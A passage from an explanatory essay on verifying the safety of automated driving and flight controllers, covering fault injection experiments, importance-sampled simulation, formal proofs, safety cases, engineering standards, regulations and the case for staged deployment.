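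Fault injection addresses what both of these assessments leave out. Engineers feed the system wrong, late or missing data and observe the result. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit for this. The user picks a fault, usually at one of four levels of severity, and the consecutive frames it will affect. One camera fault lays a delayed frame over the current one, so moving objects appear twice.

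The same fault can be much more dangerous in one manoeuvre than in another. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of driving software running on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated road. When the share of missing camera frames rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the success rate fell from 99.6 to 94 per cent for following another vehicle and from 97 to 55 per cent for overtaking.

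*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a single manoeuvre. A simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars had right of way. Its controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through one. The researchers injected errors into the list of vehicles that the controller received, then compared 9,661 runs with these errors to 8,695 without.

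Overall, the errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, which corresponds to a rise from roughly 1 to 4 per cent of runs. The average closest distance to another car shrank from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

| Injected error | Odds of collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
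| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Data arrive about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Failing to detect a vehicle was the most dangerous error. Detecting vehicles that weren't there also doubled the odds of a collision. These false detections could make the controller choose the wrong gap, as well as cause the needless braking that people often expect.

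These figures probably understate the effect of an error that actually occurs. In half of the experimental settings, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the program introduced the error, with a probability of 1 to 50 per cent, so many runs in the "error" group contained no added error. However, the controller was deliberately simple, and one with better input checks might have performed better. The experiment also covered only one junction.

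Fault injection can show what a fault does, but engineers need field data to learn how often it happens. They can also inject only the faults they have thought of. An engineer who had never considered that rinsing an aircraft could freeze two sensors at the same angle would have had no reason to test for it.

### Simulating danger more often than it happens

In ordinary simulated traffic, as on real roads, most miles are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common, then corrects for having done so. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives the correction. Each result counts in proportion to

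weight = (probability of the event in real traffic) / (probability of the event in the simulator)

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters on the road, and the simulator produces one in every ten. Each cut-in then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. If 10,000 simulated encounters include 1,000 cut-ins and 50 of them end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is

50 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 5 in 10 million 

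That is one crash in every 2 million encounters. Seeing 50 such crashes without the extra cut-ins would take about 100 million encounters, so the method is 10,000 times faster in this example. Feng and colleagues claimed a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves at the moments that mattered most, and used the weights to correct for those moves. Liu and colleagues used this approach for their laps with Autoware. Their simulation of ordinary human traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real local rate of 3.00.

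That match suggests that the simulated people drive realistically, but weighting cannot account for events that the simulator leaves out. If it never produces glare, a million runs will contain no crashes caused by glare. The estimate also depends on the assumed real-world frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the modellers believe, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. Because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware perfect object data, their crash rate includes no crashes caused by sensor faults. They acknowledge that sensor data and human behaviour are both still difficult to simulate realistically.

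### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every situation its assumptions allow. Take a rule that applies full braking when the measured distance to a stationary obstacle falls to 7.5 metres. Assume that:

- the car travels at no more than 17 mph
- the distance reading is never more than 0.5 metres too long
- the brakes take effect within 0.35 seconds, including the wait for a reading
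- the car then slows by at least 7 metres per second squared

In the worst case, the obstacle is actually 7.0 metres away. The car needs 6.8 metres to stop, as calculated earlier, so it stops before reaching the obstacle. This holds for every combination of speed, error and delay within the limits, which no finite number of test runs could establish.

The proof holds only if all its assumptions are true. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it could hit the obstacle at about 8 mph. The proof also does not apply to a child who steps out 4 metres ahead.

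Engineers can prove some properties of learned controllers too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked neural networks for a prototype system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. For one network, they proved that if an intruder was near and approaching from the left, the advice was always a strong right turn. Each network received only five numbers describing the two aircraft's positions, directions and speeds. The proof did not cover whether those numbers were accurate, so a forged position could still produce the wrong advice.

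Camera images are much harder to handle this way. Engineers can define "near" as a range of distances, but nobody has exactly defined which sets of pixels show a pedestrian. Without that definition, engineers cannot state the property they most want to prove.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The main claim in a safety case for the braking rule above is that on dry roads, at up to 17 mph, the car will stop for a stationary pedestrian who is visible from at least 8 metres away.

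| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption about input | How the operator would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule leaves enough room to stop | The proof above | Distance readings are at most 0.5 m too long | The car records every disagreement of more than 0.5 m between radar and camera |
| The sensors detect the pedestrian in time | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | The staged pedestrians and lighting resemble real ones | Staff review recordings for pedestrians whom the car detected late |
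| The car notices a faulty sensor and slows down | Fault injection with frozen, late and biased readings | The injected faults resemble real ones | Workshop checks find faults that the car did not report |

Suppose the records show that distance readings are sometimes 2 metres too long. The proof would no longer apply at 17 mph, because the car might start to respond only 5.5 metres from the pedestrian. The car needs 5.0 metres to stop from 14 mph, so the operator could lower the speed limit to 14 mph while engineers look for the cause. The weak point is that comparing radar and camera readings would miss a fault that affected both in the same way.

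Two standards help developers build such arguments. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see into low sun. Developers following it look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the known dangers and search for unknown ones. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. Ranjbar and colleagues note that its strictest level allows one failure in 100 million hours. That target applies to random hardware failures, not to how often a learned model will overlook a pedestrian.

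UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and questions that the case must address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for developers to define measurements that would show, once the product is in service, that a claim was false. It does not require every product to meet a set crash rate or pass a set road test.

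Liu and colleagues call ISO 21448 and UL 4600 inadequate for driverless cars, arguing that existing standards concentrate on the vehicle and on predetermined scenarios. That criticism fits a traditional crash-test programme better than UL 4600, which does not limit developers to a fixed set of scenarios. But they are right that a developer can follow a standard for safety arguments without showing an outsider that the car drives well.

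### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that setting out to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people will look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

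The loss of a British military aircraft supports her concern. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. The safety case left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved.

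Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and calling them "risk cases". In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) answer the objection by requiring the writers of a safety case to record reasons each claim might be false, and either rebut each reason or openly accept the remaining risk.

This reply works only if somebody is independent enough and has the time to raise serious doubts. A developer who pays the assessor and faces a launch date has reasons to prefer mild doubts. Publishing the safety case would let outsiders raise their own, though companies often object that this would reveal trade secrets.

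### What the law requires

Rules for split-second systems differ in how much evidence they demand before deployment and in how directly they deal with bad input.

| Rule | Before deployment | Bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving systems | An audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and track and road tests | The system must detect its own faults and the limits of its operating conditions, and respond safely |
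| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorisation | The Act leaves technical detail to later rules |
| US federal vehicle rules | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards; no federal approval of driving software | A rule on emergency braking covers blocked sensors; no equivalent for automated driving systems |
| European guidance on machine learning in aviation | Defined operating conditions, and evidence about training data and performance on new data | Covers data quality and monitoring of inputs in service |
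| US directive on autonomous weapons | Realistic testing, plus senior review of some weapons | Names jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure |

A UN working party approved the draft driving regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations normally come into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027. An older rule, UN Regulation 157, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. It already requires a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range.

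Britain's Act is meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than average driving, and it covers anticipation as well as reflexes, so the approach speed in Santa Monica would matter as much as the braking. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

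The United States relies more on oversight after launch. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and an order it issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes. Some states, including California, also require their own permits. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill put before Congress in early 2026, proposed requiring a safety case.

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking is more specific. As issued, it applies to new cars from September 2029 and tests for both kinds of error. The car must brake for vehicles and pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark, but must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when passing between two parked cars. It must also detect when a blocked sensor has degraded its performance and warn the driver. The warning is useful because the driver is still in charge, whereas a driverless car would need to change its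 own behaviour.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks aviation developers to show that their training data are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will work. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. But the guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It does not yet cover a learned controller that acts too fast for a pilot to intervene, the case most relevant to split-second control.

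The weapons directive, 3000.09, has a similar gap. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this approval but still need realistic testing. The Patriot shootdowns show that supervision may add little when the operator has a minute to decide and no independent information.

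### Waiting for proof or starting small

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND report, compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed them on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were nearly perfect. In most of the futures it modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Early cars prevented some deaths immediately, and experience on the road helped later cars improve.

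The conclusion depends on the cars being safer at launch, which developers cannot yet prove for deaths. It also depends on scale. Assuming 40,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars would save about 800 lives annually if they covered a tenth of American mileage and caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than people. A fleet of Waymo's size in early 2026 drives about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would cause about two deaths. Even if its cars were perfect, holding back such a fleet for a year would directly lead to at most about two more deaths, so learning is the stronger reason to deploy at this stage.

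Staged deployment lets a developer learn while limiting the harm. Over 10 million miles, by the insurance institute's figures, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes. A system twice as dangerous would have about 30, and one with 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers would have about three. A first stage of that length would probably be enough to tell the two systems apart, with about 15 extra injury crashes if the system proved to be the more dangerous one. The developer would learn little about deaths, or about a rare fault that could affect every car on the same day.

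The people exposed to those extra crashes often did not choose the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, and the company expects to profit from it, but Elaine Herzberg and the girl in Santa Monica had no such choice. In Britain, a 2018 law makes insurers compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, though the victims still bear the injury. Human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without their consent, so the lack of consent does not rule out deployment. But it gives pedestrians a strong claim to protection in the early stages, such as lower speeds near schools.

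For cars, starting small is the better policy if the developer already has good evidence from the methods above and if, before the first stage begins, someone other than the developer sets the conditions for expanding and stopping. The case for starting small is weaker for a flight-control system, because a single failure can kill everyone on board and an aircraft in flight has no safe state. A developer can start by running the new software alongside the existing controls without letting it control the aircraft, which exposes the software to real input at almost no risk to passengers.
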